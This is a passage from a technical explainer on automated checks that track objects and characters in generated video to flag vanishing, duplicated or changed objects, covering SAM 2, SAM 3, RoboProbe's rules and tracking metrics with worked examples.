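# Automated tracking checks for object permanence and character identity in long generated video

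## What the checks look for and the tools they use

A video generator is a model that produces video from a text prompt, a starting image or both. Its output often contains objects that vanish, duplicate or turn into something else, and characters who look like different people after a cut. Automated tracking checks are programs that search for these errors by finding the objects in each frame, following them through the video and comparing how they look at different times. Much of this work relies on object permanence, a term borrowed from developmental psychology. Here it means that an object, once shown, continues to exist unless the video gives a reason for it to be gone. *World Consistency Score* (Rakheja, Ashdhir and colleagues, 2025) defines it almost the same way and gives two examples of an acceptable reason: the object has left the frame, or another object hides it from the camera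 (occlusion).

### Four errors in one clip

Suppose a generator makes a 40-second clip at 24 frames per second, for a total of 960 frames. A woman in a café puts a red cup down on a table, walks behind a pillar and comes out on the other side. At 25 seconds, the video cuts to a camera closer to the table, and she walks back into view and sits down. The cut divides the clip into two shots, or continuous stretches of video between cuts.

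Several errors are possible here. The cup may vanish from the table although nobody has touched it, or two red cups may appear where there was one. A teapot may appear beside the cup although no one brought it. The woman who sits down may wear the same coat but have a different face. This is an identity violation, which means that a character or object that should be the same one no longer looks like it. It is also an identity violation if the cup comes back as a glass.

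Researchers classify these errors differently, which affects any comparison of their figures. *RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni and colleagues, 2026), which tests generated videos of robots at work, groups vanishing, duplication and sudden appearance under object persistence, and scores changes of shape and appearance separately. *From Priors to Perception* (2026) includes abrupt changes of quantity in its category of identity violations, so a duplicated cup would count as an identity error.

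An object can also vanish while it is hidden from view. *From Priors to Perception* gives the example of a basket that descends over a ball on a table and then lifts to reveal bare wood. Each frame is possible on its own, and none shows the ball disappearing. The error is in the order of events, so a check can find it only by keeping some representation of the ball while the basket covers it. The pillar in the café blocks the view in the same way.

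Most absences in a film are not errors. A pillar may hide a woman for a second or two, or she may step out of the frame. A cut to a closer shot may leave out the pillar and half the customers, and a waiter may carry her cup away. The prompt may also ask for a change. If it has her return in evening dress, the new clothes are correct, but a new face is still an error. *Spotlight* (Chinchure, Ravi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 600 generated videos with hand-marked errors, counts implausible content as an error only where the creative premise of the prompt does not justify it.

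For videos with many shots, *EntityBench* (2026) supplies a schedule of the characters, objects and locations that belong in each shot, so a check can compare the picture with the plan. Without a schedule, a check must infer from the picture alone whether an object should be visible, and sometimes the picture does not show enough to decide. *OPIS* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well generators preserve the objects in a starting image, therefore marks unresolved cases as unknown instead of failures. It does not count objects that are clearly hidden, out of view or too small.

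### Why reviewers miss them

Experiments on film viewers suggest that a person watching the café clip might not notice a new face at once. For *Failure to detect changes to attended objects in motion pictures*, Levin and Simons made short films in which a different person replaced the only actor across a cut. *Change blindness*, their 1997 review, reports that 67% of viewers missed the replacement, although the actor was the centre of the scene and viewers could describe the action accurately. Viewers who knew to look for changes had little trouble. Professional films contain the same kind of error, and the review mentions chess pieces that disappear from the board between two shots of *Ace Ventura: When Nature Calls*.

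In another of the films, two women talked at a table, and between cuts one woman's scarf disappeared and the plates changed. One explanation, from *Demystifying visual awareness*, is that a viewer who does not know which details will matter takes in the general scene. That impression can be rich and still be the same with or without the scarf.

People also miss many errors in generated video. Chinchure and colleagues asked people to list the errors in 80 clips and compared the lists with their reference annotations. Under a strict test, which required both the time and the explanation to match, people found 12.1% of the appearance and disappearance errors, in clips that averaged 6.5 seconds. This figure overstates how much people miss, because the reference list pools the work of several annotators, different people notice different things, and few have the patience to write down everything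 they see. People do far better when the question is narrow. In *What's the Catch?* (2026), participants who had to decide whether a clip contained a temporal anomaly, such as swapped frames, were right 75.0% to 91.7% of the time, depending on the dataset.

A flag is a check's report that a given object in given frames probably breaks permanence or identity, which gives the reviewer of a long video a narrow question to answer. A useful flag for the café clip might read: "Red cup, frames 310 to 600, track ends in the middle of the picture with nothing in front of it." The reviewer can jump to frame 310 and decide in seconds. Chinchure and colleagues specify errors similarly, with a start time, an end time, a type and a written reason. How close the reported frame must be to the real one depends on the use, but current checks can be close. For object persistence, the frame that Yang and colleagues'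 system reported was a median of 5 frames from the one a human annotator had marked, compared with 31.5 for always guessing the middle of the video.

### The tools

An object detector takes one frame and returns a box around each object it finds. Some detectors, such as GroundingDINO, accept a text description, so a user can search for "red cup". A segmentation model marks the exact pixels that belong to an object. That set of pixels is the object's mask.

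A tracker follows an object from frame to frame and produces a track, which is the series of masks, boxes or positions it assigns to that object. Many current trackers are segmentation models with a memory of earlier frames. A point tracker estimates the path of a single point on a surface, such as a spot on a cup's handle, and marks whether the point is visible or hidden in each frame. Many such paths together show whether a surface moves as one piece or breaks apart.

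To compare appearance, a check turns each image region into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes how the region looks. Similar regions get similar lists. The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds the products, and divides the sum by the product of the lists' lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. If the cup gives (3, 4) early in the clip and (4, 3) later, the sum is 12 + 12 = 24, each list has length 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. If the object on the table later gives (4, −3) instead, the sum is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0.

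Re-identification compares sightings separated by a gap or a cut to decide whether they show the same individual. Someone has to choose a similarity threshold strict enough to reject a lookalike but loose enough that a character isn't flagged whenever she turns her head. Shot detection finds the cuts, typically from an abrupt change between neighbouring frames. It has to run early because position is unreliable across a cut, where a cup can jump from the left of the picture to the right simply because the camera moved.

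The last tool is a vision-language model judge, a model that reads images and text and answers a question about whether the video contains an error. It can use context that a tracker lacks, for instance that a waiter has just cleared the table. But it sees only a sample of the frames. Yang and colleagues give their judge 16 frames per video, or one every two and a half seconds if spread evenly over the café clip, so it can miss a cup that disappears for one second. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) warns that small or repeated objects and temporary occlusion can also lead a judge to report duplications, disappearances and identity changes that never happened.

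### Measures of overlap and agreement

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how much two masks overlap. It is the number of pixels the masks share divided by the number in at least one of them. If two 100-pixel masks share 80 pixels, they cover 120 in total, so their IoU is 80/120, or about 0.67. IoU helps to tell whether an object has been duplicated in the video or the detector has counted it twice. If two cup masks in the same frame have a high IoU, they are almost certainly one cup that the detector found twice. Wang and colleagues delete such repeats when they build their list of objects. Masks with an IoU of zero may well show two cups.

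Other measures, such as AUROC, compare a check's output with human labels. AUROC is the probability that a check scores a random faulty video as worse than a random fault-free one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. On 880 videos of robot tasks, 177 of them with a persistence error, Yang and colleagues report 0.957 for their check and 0.919 for the best vision-language model judge on its own. AUROC measures only the ordering, but a working check also needs a cut-off for flagging videos. At the cut-off they chose, their check flagged 12.3% of 130 real recordings, which are assumed to show nothing vanishing or doubling.

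Spearman rank correlation is suitable when people grade the videos. It compares two rankings of the same videos, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. With no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of videos and d is the difference between a video's two ranks. If a check and a panel of viewers rank four videos in the same order except that the middle two are swapped, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

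Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. It is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed share of agreement and c is the share expected by chance. The correction matters because errors are often rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 10% of videos as faulty and agree on 90% of all videos. If they had each marked 10% at random, they would still have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. The two annotators who labeled the robot videos had a higher kappa, between 0.67 and 0.86, and agreed on 85.7% to 94.6% of videos, depending on the type of error. Their disagreements also limit what any check's agreement with the labels can show, since the labels themselves are not fully reliable.

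### From frames to a flag

Most checks use these tools in the same order. They find the objects, link them into tracks, compare their appearance, apply rules, and report the results. For example, the persistence check of Yang and colleagues starts with the object that the robot is to handle. A detector proposes boxes on every third frame, an embedding model keeps the boxes that most resemble the object, and a segmentation model turns them into masks. A second embedding model then links the masks into tracks, bridging short occlusions. Rules over the tracks score the three persistence errors, and the worst of them determines the tracking score. The check then converts this score and a vision-language model judge's score to percentile ranks and averages them.

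The check includes a judge because the tracking follows only one object. In the café, if the check tracked the cup, it would detect every change to the cup, but the judge would check the teapot in only 16 frames. Tracking every object takes more computation and introduces more errors, so designers have to choose which objects to track.

Wang and colleagues list every suitable object in the starting image, often dozens, and match the objects in later frames one to one against that fixed list. Because the list never includes objects from generated frames, gradual drift in the video cannot change what later frames are compared against. They also score presence and identity separately. Across eight generators, presence scores ranged from 85.63 to 93.49 out of 100, and identity scores from 28.12 to 36.88. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because a frame that passes on presence earns full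 marks, while one that passes on identity earns only the average cosine similarity of its objects, which is nearly always below 1. Still, finding something cup-shaped on the table is much weaker evidence of object permanence than finding the same cup there.

A mistake early in the chain makes every later step unreliable. If the tracker drifts from the cup to a red napkin, the appearance comparison will find a change, and the check will wrongly flag it as the generator's error. To prevent this, *PhyCoVE* (2026), a benchmark for physical video editing, has people compare every track with its video and prompt the tracker again where it has drifted or lost its target.

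### Why an average over frames is not enough

An older and much simpler method skips objects altogether. Huang, He and colleagues (2023), in *VBench*, a widely used set of tests for video generators, define a subject-consistency score from embeddings of whole frames. They use DINO, an image model that is sensitive to differences between members of the same class, which makes it a reasonable choice for identity. With dₜ the embedding of frame t, scaled to length 1, and T the number of frames, the score is

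S = 1/(T − 1) × Σ ½(d₁·dₜ + dₜ₋₁·dₜ), summed over t = 2 to T.

The check compares each frame with the first frame and the one just before it, then averages all the similarities to get the score.

If a typical frame of the café clip contributes 0.98 to this formula, and the cup's disappearance for one second lowers the contribution of those 24 frames to 0.93, the clip's score falls by 0.05 × 24/959, a little over 0.001. A passing shadow could lower it as much. The cut at second 25 lowers it far more, although nothing is wrong, because every later frame shows the room from another angle and resembles the first frame less. Because each embedding describes a whole frame, even a plot of the similarities over time would show only that something changed, not whether it was the cup, the woman or the light.

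Huang and colleagues built the score to compare generators, and they average it again over all of a generator's videos, so it wasn't designed for any of this. It also has trouble comparing generators. In *VideoScore*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2024) point out that most generators of the time scored over 97% on consistency, which they call a massive overestimate. They also tested a simpler related measure, the DINO similarity of neighbouring frames, against human ratings of temporal consistency and found a Spearman correlation of about 0.30. In *VideoGen-Eval*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to averaging, which hides brief local faults, and add that such scores favour still scenes.

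In *OPIS*, Wang and colleagues give a frame a presence score of zero if any object that should be visible is missing, however well the other objects are preserved.

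## How segmentation models follow an object through a video

A check that scores objects individually needs a mask for each object, which marks the pixels that belong to it in every frame. A mask propagator starts from one marked object and carries its mask forward through the video. Tracking by detection finds objects in each frame separately, then links the detections into tracks. Meta's SAM 2 is a mask propagator, and its successor, SAM 3, combines the two methods.

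### SAM 2, step by step

SAM 2 needs a prompt (a click, box or mask) that marks the object on any frame. For example, a check might draw a box around the red cup in frame 1 of the café clip. *SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024) describes what the model then does on each later frame.

An image encoder turns the frame into a grid of feature vectors, each summarizing one patch of the picture. Nothing in these features marks the cup as the object to follow yet.

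The next step, memory attention, compares the new frame with a memory bank, which holds features of earlier frames and the masks the model gave them. In the calculation given in *Lean-SAM2* (2026), the model computes queries Q = F·W_Q from the new frame's features F, and keys K = M·W_K and values V = M·W_V from the memory bank's contents M. The three W matrices are learned. The model compares each query with every key and adds up the values, giving the most weight to the closest matches. A patch that looks like the remembered cup therefore picks up features that mark it as part of the cup.

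A mask decoder then proposes three masks because a prompt can be ambiguous. For example, a click on a tyre may mean the tyre or the whole bicycle. The decoder predicts each mask's IoU with the true mask, and the model keeps the mask with the highest predicted IoU. The decoder also scores whether the object is visible. *SAM2Long* (2024), which extends SAM 2 to longer videos, interprets a positive score as present, a negative score as absent, and the distance from zero as the model's confidence. This score is the most direct signal SAM 2 offers for a permanence check. However, it should be negative both for a cup hidden behind a waiter's arm and for a cup that has vanished from a bare table.

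Finally, a memory encoder combines the chosen mask with the frame's features and stores the result in a memory bank. The bank always keeps the prompted frame and, by default, the six most recent frames. According to *A Distractor-Aware Memory for Visual Object Tracking with SAM2* (2024), each new frame replaces the oldest of the six. At 24 frames per second, the six frames cover a quarter of a second.

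Ravi and colleagues found that keeping eight recent frames in the bank instead of six raised mask accuracy by at most 0.7 points out of 100 on their test sets. The bank also stores an object pointer for each frame, a short vector from the decoder that summarizes the object. Adding the pointers raised accuracy by 3.8 points on SA-V, their own video dataset, and by 4.6 on LVOSv2, a benchmark of long videos, but made no difference on average across nine other datasets. In *An Analysis of Data Transformation Effects on Segment Anything 2*, Bromley, Moore and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to draw a box around the object from its pointer alone. The boxes were rough but followed the object, so the pointer carries at least some information about position.

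SAM 2 can follow several objects in one video, but it runs the memory and the decoder separately for each object and passes no information between them, so two tracks can end up on the same object.

### What SAM 3 adds

SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) accepts a short noun phrase such as "red cup" and returns a mask and an identity number for every matching object. It combines a detector, which examines each frame on its own, with a tracker that has the same design as SAM 2. The two are separate because the detector should respond to all red cups alike, while the tracker has to tell one red cup from another.

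The detector's confidence in a candidate is the product of two probabilities: that the phrase applies to anything in the frame, and that this candidate matches if it does. With 0.95 and 0.90, the product is 0.855. If the cup vanishes and the first probability falls to 0.20, a red napkin that scores 0.90 on the second gets 0.18, below the 0.5 that the evaluation requires. Training also helped prevent false detections. Carion and colleagues added phrases for things that an earlier version had wrongly detected in a picture, and the correlation between predicted and actual presence rose from 0.44 to 0.68.

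On each frame, the tracker carries its existing masks forward, the detector searches the frame afresh, and a matching step pairs the two sets of masks by IoU. Any unmatched detection starts a new track. On every sixteenth frame, the model also looks for detections that closely match a tracked mask (an IoU of at least 0.8, with both confidences above 0.8) and restarts the tracker for that object from the detector's mask. This gives the memory a recent reference that the tracker did not produce.

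The original SAM 3 repeats the tracking work for every object. Meta's March 2026 update, *SAM 3.1*, handles up to 16 objects in a single pass, so a check that follows 40 objects needs three passes instead of 40. Meta reports that this raises the speed from 16 to 32 frames per second on one H100 processor for videos with a medium number of objects. Accuracy on masks changed little, while accuracy for named objects rose on some benchmarks and fell on others.

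### Tracking by detection

Tracking by detection links boxes across frames instead of carrying a mask forward. A detector returns boxes and confidence scores for each frame, and a linking program decides which boxes show the same object. A typical linker predicts each object's next position from its track's recent motion, compares the predictions with the new boxes, and chooses the one-to-one pairing with the best total score. The score often includes a comparison of embeddings as well. An unmatched box starts a new track, and a track that stays unmatched for a set number of frames ends. The persistence check in *RoboProbe* also links separate detections, but uses its own scoring formula.

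A missed detection leaves a gap in the track, and a long gap splits it in two. A false detection does less lasting damage than a wrong mask in SAM 2, because the detector's next search doesn't depend on it. But if two identical cups slide past each other on a tray, the linker may swap their identities, and nothing in later frames will correct the swap.

### Finding a second cup

If the generator puts a second red cup on the table at frame 400, SAM 2, prompted with the original cup, still outputs only one track. Its mask may stay on the first cup, jump to the second or spread over both. A check that relies on SAM 2 alone therefore can't count the cups. Tracking by detection would reveal the extra cup, because the detector returns two boxes at frame 400 and the linker has a track for only one of them. SAM 3 would also reveal it, since its detector works the same way.

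But the detector needs the right phrase. A search for "red cup" will not find a teapot that appears beside the cup. Ravi and colleagues prompted SAM 2 without words by placing a regular grid of points over the first frame and having the model propose an object at each point. This finds only objects visible in the first frame, so a check would have to repeat the grid later in the video to catch the teapot.

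SAM 3 also has filters that could delete errors that a check is meant to find. Each new track goes through a confirmation window, by default the current frame and the next 15. A frame counts +1 if a detection overlaps the track and −1 if not, and the model drops the track if the sum is negative. A second cup that appears for only five frames scores 5 − 11 = −6, so the model removes it from the output. In real footage, such a brief object is usually a detector mistake, but in generated video, the cup may really have appeared on screen.

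Another filter removes the newer of two tracks if both overlap the same detection, with an IoU of at least 0.1, for eight or more frames of the window. This doesn't affect two cups standing apart, but it may remove the track of a copy that slowly slides out of the original, at least until the copy has moved clear. A duplication check built on SAM 3 should probably loosen these filters and accept more false detections.

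### How researchers score trackers

The standard measure for masks is J&F, the average of two scores, J and F. J is the average IoU between the tracker's masks and the true masks. F compares their outlines and equals 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the predicted outline that lies close to the true one, and recall R is the share of the true outline that lies close to the predicted one. If J is 0.80, P is 0.90 and R is 0.60, then F is 0.72 and J&F is 0.76, which papers usually print as 76.

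J&F suits a tracker that follows objects someone has already marked. A tracker that also has to find the objects and keep them apart needs other measures, such as the number of identity switches. An identity switch occurs when the identity number assigned to a real object changes. If the cup is visible for 100 frames and a tracker boxes it perfectly in each one, but labels it object 1 for the first 60 frames and object 2 for the last 40, the tracker has made one identity switch.

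IDF1 measures how much of the video the tracker labels consistently. The calculation pairs each real object with at most one track, choosing the pairing that gives the most correct frames. IDF1 is then 2·IDTP/(2·IDTP + IDFP + IDFN), where IDTP counts boxes that agree with the pairing, IDFP the tracker's remaining boxes and IDFN the remaining real ones. In the example, the cup pairs with object 1, so IDTP is 60, IDFP and IDFN are 40 each, and IDF1 is 120/200 = 0.60. If the cup's number had changed for a single frame and then changed back, IDF1 would be 0.99 despite two identity switches, so the number of switches alone is a poor guide to how much of the video is mislabeled.

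HOTA measures both how well a tracker finds objects and how well it keeps their identities. Detection accuracy is the number of correct boxes divided by the total of correct, missed and false boxes. Association accuracy is the average score of the correct boxes, where a box's score is the number of frames in which its track correctly covers its object, divided by the number in which either the track or the object appears. HOTA is the square root of the product of these two accuracies, averaged over a range of overlap thresholds for counting a box as correct. In the cup example, detection accuracy is 1. Sixty boxes score 60/100 and forty score 40/100, so association accuracy is 0.52 and HOTA is about 0.72.

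Carion and colleagues used a variant of HOTA to compare the designs described above. On SA-V videos, SAM 3 scored 58.0 and human annotators 70.5. Replacing SAM 3's tracker with a program that links detections lowered its score only to 55.7, but keeping the tracker and swapping the detector for LLMDet lowered it to 30.1. The other two test sets showed the same pattern. The contrast is exaggerated because LLMDet had not trained on this kind of data, but a check that looks for named objects evidently depends heavily on its detector. The linking method mattered more on OVIS, a benchmark with heavy occlusion, where SAM 3 scored 60.5 on a different measure and its detector with simple linking scored 55.1.

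None of these measures can score a newly generated clip directly, because they all need ground truth, the correct masks or boxes, which people usually draw. Annotators working for Ravi and colleagues averaged 37.8 seconds per frame when they drew masks with only a still-image tool. At the six frames per second they used, the café clip has 240 frames, so the cup alone would take two and a half hours. Using SAM 2 to draft the masks cut the time to 4.5 seconds per frame, or 18 minutes for the cup, but any tracker mistake the annotator overlooks becomes part of the ground truth.

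Even with perfect ground truth, benchmark scores would measure the tracker's performance rather than the generator's. If a cup vanishes at frame 310, annotators draw no mask from that frame on, and a tracker that reports the cup absent gets full marks. If the cup slowly turns into a glass, annotators have to decide for themselves whether it is still the same object. Benchmark scores can help estimate how often a tracker fails on real footage, and so how much a check should rely on its tracks.

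### How one wrong mask spoils a track

*When Trackers Fail* (Bundele, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes propagation as a loop. The mask for frame t depends on the picture and on the memory left by frame t − 1, and the new mask goes into the memory for frame t + 1. Suppose the woman in the café passes a customer in a similar coat, and the mask jumps to the customer. The model stores the customer's picture as an example of the woman. On the next frame, the customer matches the newest memory very well, so the mask stays on the customer. After six frames, all the recent memories show the wrong person.

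The prompted frame still shows the right woman, which is sometimes enough for the tracker to recover. But that frame may be hundreds of frames old and show her from a different angle. The visibility score doesn't reveal the mistake either, because the customer is in plain view.

Lookalikes are a particular problem. Bromley and colleagues pasted several similar objects into a video and visualized SAM 2's features at each stage. All the similar objects stood out after memory attention, and the target stood out alone only after the next stage, which brings in the prompt. They judged this by eye from a few sample frames, so it is suggestive at best, but it fits Ravi and colleagues' report that SAM 2 can confuse objects in crowded scenes or lose them after long occlusions. Ravi and colleagues give identical juggling balls as a hard case. SAM 2 may also fail at a cut, so a check should restart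 it in each new shot.

Errors have more time to build up in a long video. If a tracker had a 1% chance of jumping to the wrong object in any given second and never recovered, it would still be following the right object in about 67% of cases after 40 seconds, but in only about 5% after five minutes. Training only partly prepares trackers for such lengths. Ravi and colleagues trained SAM 2 on sequences of 8 frames and then 16, and Carion and colleagues define SAM 3's task for videos of up to 30 seconds, which is shorter than the café clip.

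Tracking depends heavily on the stored masks, as a software fault in SAM 3 shows. *SAM3RL* (2026) reports that SAM 3's video program can read a mask before it has finished copying it, and so store leftover data from the previous video as its first reference. The tracker then loses the object from the next frame onward. This happens only when the prompt is a box, the program keeps its tracking data in the computer's main memory, and it has already processed another video in the same run. A check that processes clips in batches could easily meet all three conditions, and the object would then seem to vanish at the start of the clip.

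### Remedies and what they gain

Most remedies control what enters the memory. SAMURAI uses the object's motion to choose which frames to keep, so a mask that suddenly jumps across the frame is less likely to become a reference. *A Distractor-Aware Memory for Visual Object Tracking with SAM2* describes a memory that explicitly represents nearby objects the tracker might confuse with the target. SeC adds a higher-level concept of the object, which should change less between scenes than the object's exact appearance.

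SAM2Long postpones the decision by keeping several possible histories of the object and selecting among them by their accumulated confidence (*SAM3Dual*, 2026). In the café, one history might follow the customer while another treats the woman as hidden behind the pillar. If she comes out a second later, SAM2Long can still select the second history. However, this takes more computer memory. *SAM3RL* reports that SAM2Long needs 600 gigabytes for the longest video in one tracking benchmark, against 348 for most other methods.

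Carion and colleagues compared several of these methods with SAM 2.1, the improved release of SAM 2, and with SAM 3. The scores are J&F:

| Benchmark | SAM 2.1 | SAMURAI | SAM2Long | SeC | SAM 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVOSv2 (long videos) | 79.6 | 84.2 | 85.9 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| SA-V test | 78.4 | 80.0 | 81.2 | 81.7 | 84.4 |
| MOSEv2 (complex scenes) | 47.9 | 51.1 | 51.5 | 53.8 | 60.3 |
| MOSEv1 | 77.9 | 72.6 | 75.2 | 75.3 | 78.4 |

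On long videos, the three add-on methods gain 4.6 to 6.9 points over SAM 2.1. Their losses on MOSEv1 may have little to do with memory. The SAM 2.1 figures match those of a version that Ravi and colleagues trained partly on MOSE videos, but the released model was trained without those videos. The add-ons probably started from the released model, which would have put them at a disadvantage on MOSEv1. SAM 3 does best throughout, but it also has a new image encoder and more training data, so its lead doesn't measure how much its memory rules help. Bundele and colleagues use a second model to verify and correct the tracker, and report gains over SAM 3 of 1.2 points on LVOSv2 and 2.7 on another benchmark, SecVOS.

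SAM 3 protects its memory by storing only frames where the object is present with high confidence and by refreshing the tracker from the detector. The confidence filter doesn't protect against a lookalike in plain view, and the refresh can hide a generator's error. If the red cup gradually becomes a different red cup, the detector still finds a red cup in the same place, and each refresh makes the changed cup the new reference. The track never breaks, so an identity check must also compare the cup with its appearance early in the clip.

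## Rules that flag vanished, duplicated and suddenly appearing objects

Tracking checks use rules to decide which track endings, gaps and new tracks count as errors. The simplest rule measures how long each object stays in view.

### The share of frames in which an object remains

The World Consistency Score, proposed by Rakheja and colleagues, includes a term for object permanence. Let vᵢ(t) be 1 if the tracker finds object i in frame t and 0 if it doesn't, let sᵢ be the first frame in which it finds the object, and let T be the number of frames. For N objects, the term is

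OP = (1/N) × Σᵢ [Σₜ vᵢ(t) / (T − sᵢ + 1)], where t runs from sᵢ to T.

Each object contributes the share of frames, from its first appearance onward, in which it is visible. The term is 1 if every object stays visible to the end.

Suppose a 120-frame clip shows a table, a cup and a waiter, all visible from frame 1. The waiter walks out of the picture after frame 40. The table and the cup contribute 1 each, the waiter contributes 40/120, and OP is 0.78. In a second clip, the waiter stays but the cup vanishes from the table after frame 80. The cup contributes 80/120 and OP is 0.89. The second clip contains a real error but scores higher, only because the cup vanished later than the waiter left.

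The formula also raises the score for objects that appear from nowhere, although Rakheja and colleagues want to penalize them. If a teapot appears beside the cup at frame 61 and stays, it is visible in all 60 frames that count for it. Adding it to the clip with the departing waiter raises OP from 0.78 to 0.83. A duplicated cup that stays would have the same effect.

To allow for exits and occlusion, Rakheja and colleagues suggest a smaller penalty if the object was moving towards the edge in its last few frames, or if another object's mask covers it entirely. They don't specify how close to the edge the object must be, how many frames to check or how much smaller the penalty should be. Their simpler fallback, penalizing whatever vanishes in the middle of the video and never returns, would still penalize the waiter.

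The paper proposes a score but does not test it, and leaves the implementation to future work. The 0.80 correlation with human judgments listed in one of its tables is a target. One planned test was to erase an object partway through a good video and check whether the permanence term falls. It would fall, but the example above suggests that it would also fall for many good videos in which nothing was erased.

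A rule based on where a track ends handles the waiter better. In *PEDRA*, a test of how realistically generators depict pedestrians, Appelle and Lynch (2025) count a disappearance when a track's last position is in the central 80% of the frame, which leaves a 10% margin at each edge. This rule flags the cup, whose track ends in the middle of the frame, but not the waiter, whose track ends in the margin. It would also count a pedestrian who walks through a shop door in the middle of the picture, or one the tracker loses. They therefore compare the rate in generated videos with the rate in real footage of pedestrians, where no one truly vanishes.

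### How RoboProbe builds its tracks

Yang and colleagues did implement and test their rules. Suppose the object that RoboProbe has to follow is a red cup.

A small vision-language model first looks at sample frames and names the object in at most five words, such as "red cup". GroundingDINO then searches for that name in every third frame and in the last one. It returns up to 12 boxes per frame, each with a confidence of at least 0.10. Because this threshold is so low, it rarely misses the cup but also returns many other things. When two boxes overlap heavily, a standard clean-up step removes the less confident one.

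SigLIP, an embedding model, then compares each box with the cup in the first frame, and the check keeps the three most similar boxes. SAM 3 turns these boxes into masks, and DINOv2, another embedding model, computes an embedding for each mask. If at least 90% of one mask lies inside another, the check treats the two as the same object.

The next step links masks in nearby frames. Each possible link has a cost:

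cost = 0.75 × (1 − similarity) + 0.25 × d

Here, similarity compares the two embeddings, and d is the distance between the centres of the two boxes, measured in this example as a fraction of the picture's width. If the cup has moved by 0.04 and its embedding has a similarity of 0.92 to the earlier one, the link's score is 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.07. A blue bowl at the same distance with a similarity of 0.40 would have a score of 0.45 + 0.01 = 0.46, so the track continues with the cup, which has the lower score. The linking is greedy, meaning the program accepts links one at a time and doesn't revise them.

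The tracker cannot link two detections if their similarity is below 0.25 or they are more than six frames apart. Because the detector runs on every third frame, the six-frame limit allows exactly one missed detection. A cup detected at frame 60 and next at frame 66 keeps its track, but if the next detection is at frame 69, a new track begins.

### The conditions for each error

The duplication rule checks each frame for two masks that both resemble the target, have similar sizes and don't overlap. The video's duplication score comes from the frame with the strongest such pair.

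The pop-in rule flags a track that resembles the target and starts partway through the video while the target is still present. The new object must overlap the target by no more than 10%, lie at least one object size away from it, and coexist with it for at least six frames.

The vanishing rule flags a stable track that stops too early. The track must contain at least five detections of the object over at least 12 frames. It must end at least six frames before the video does and away from the edge of the picture, and no other track may continue it.

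### One cup, four endings

Take a clip with frames numbered 0 to 120. The detector runs on frames 0, 3, 6 and so on, and finds the cup every time up to frame 60. By then it has seen the cup 21 times, well away from the edge of the picture, so the track is stable. What the rules return depends on what happens next:

| After frame 60 | Track | Duplication | Pop-in | Vanishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
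| The cup is gone for good | Ends at frame 60 | No | No | Yes |
| A hand hides it in frames 61–64 | Continues at frame 66 | No | No | No |
| A hand hides it in frames 61–90 | Ends at frame 60; another starts at frame 93 | No | No | Only if the later track doesn't count as a continuation |
| A hand hides it until the end | Ends at frame 60 | No | No | Yes, wrongly |

The vanishing rule works as intended when the cup is really gone. The track ends 60 frames before the video does, and no other track continues it. The check reports frame 60, the last frame in which it detected the cup.

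The four-frame occlusion causes one missed detection, at frame 63, and the linker bridges the gap. However, this depends on when the occlusion starts. If the hand instead covers the cup for the four frames from 63 to 66, the detector misses it twice and next finds it at frame 69. The gap between detections is then nine frames, and the track breaks.

After the longer occlusion, the cup has two tracks. The pop-in rule doesn't apply, because the original track is no longer present when the new one starts. The vanishing rule depends on whether the later track continues the earlier one, and Yang and colleagues don't specify how soon, how close or how similar it must be. Generous limits would keep the rule from flagging a cup hidden by a hand, but the rule would also miss a cup that disappears in plain view for a second and then comes back, because the two cases can produce the same tracks.

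If a hand covers a cup and never moves away, the tracks are identical to those of a cup that vanished. None of the vanishing conditions considers what is in front of the object, so telling the two cases apart requires a separate occlusion test.

### From three rules to one score

The three rules produce scores on different scales, so RoboProbe converts each score to a percentile rank among the 887 videos that the check could score. This rank is roughly the share of those videos that score no higher. The tracking score T is the largest of the three ranks, so one clear event of any kind is enough to raise it.

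A vision-language model judge, Gemini 4 Argon, supplies the other half of the score. It receives 16 evenly spaced frames, each stamped with its number, and estimates the probability a that any object in the scene appears from nowhere or has been duplicated. Its instructions exclude objects already visible in the first frame, objects that come into view normally from behind the robot, and shadows. If the judge gives no valid answer, the check marks the video as incomplete instead of giving it a zero. Writing ρ for the percentile rank, the final score is

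V = ½ × [ρ(a) + ρ(T)].

T is the largest of three ranks, which makes high values more common, so it needs to be ranked again. Suppose the vanished cup has a rank of 0.98 for vanishing and lower ranks for the other two rules, so T is 0.98. If the three ranks were independent and had no ties, about 0.98³ = 94% of videos would have a lower T, and ρ(T) would be 0.94.

The question to the judge doesn't mention disappearance, so nothing in it prompts the judge to report a high probability for a vanished cup. If ρ(a) is 0.40, V is ½ × (0.40 + 0.94) = 0.67. If another video contains a second cup with the same tracking score, and the judge detects it with ρ(a) at 0.96, V is 0.95. The vanished cup ranks much lower even though the tracking evidence is equally strong in both videos.

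Yang and colleagues left vanishing out of the judge's question because it was rare in the videos they used for development. It is also rare in their test set, where only 4 of the 163 persistence errors they reviewed involve a vanishing object. The check's close agreement with human labels is therefore mostly evidence about duplication and pop-in. A film studio worried about disappearing props should probably add vanishing to the question and test the combined score again. It would also need to test the equal weights, which Yang and colleagues never tuned.

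*Can 4D Foundation Models Remember?* (2026) describes a stricter way to combine a tracker with a judge. An object counts as persisting only if SAM 2 still tracks it and the judge, a vision-language model, recognizes it as the same object. In one example, SAM 2 correctly marks a tree as lost, but the judge wrongly matches other trees nearby to the original. In two others, SAM 2 keeps tracking a blob that no longer looks like the object, and the judge rejects it.

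Under this rule, a low score from the judge can't offset a clear disappearance. The disadvantage is that false rejections add up. If the tracker and the judge each wrongly reject 5% of valid objects, independently of each other, the combination rejects 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of them. Averaging is less likely to reject a valid object when only one of the two is wrong.

### Why a percentile needs other videos

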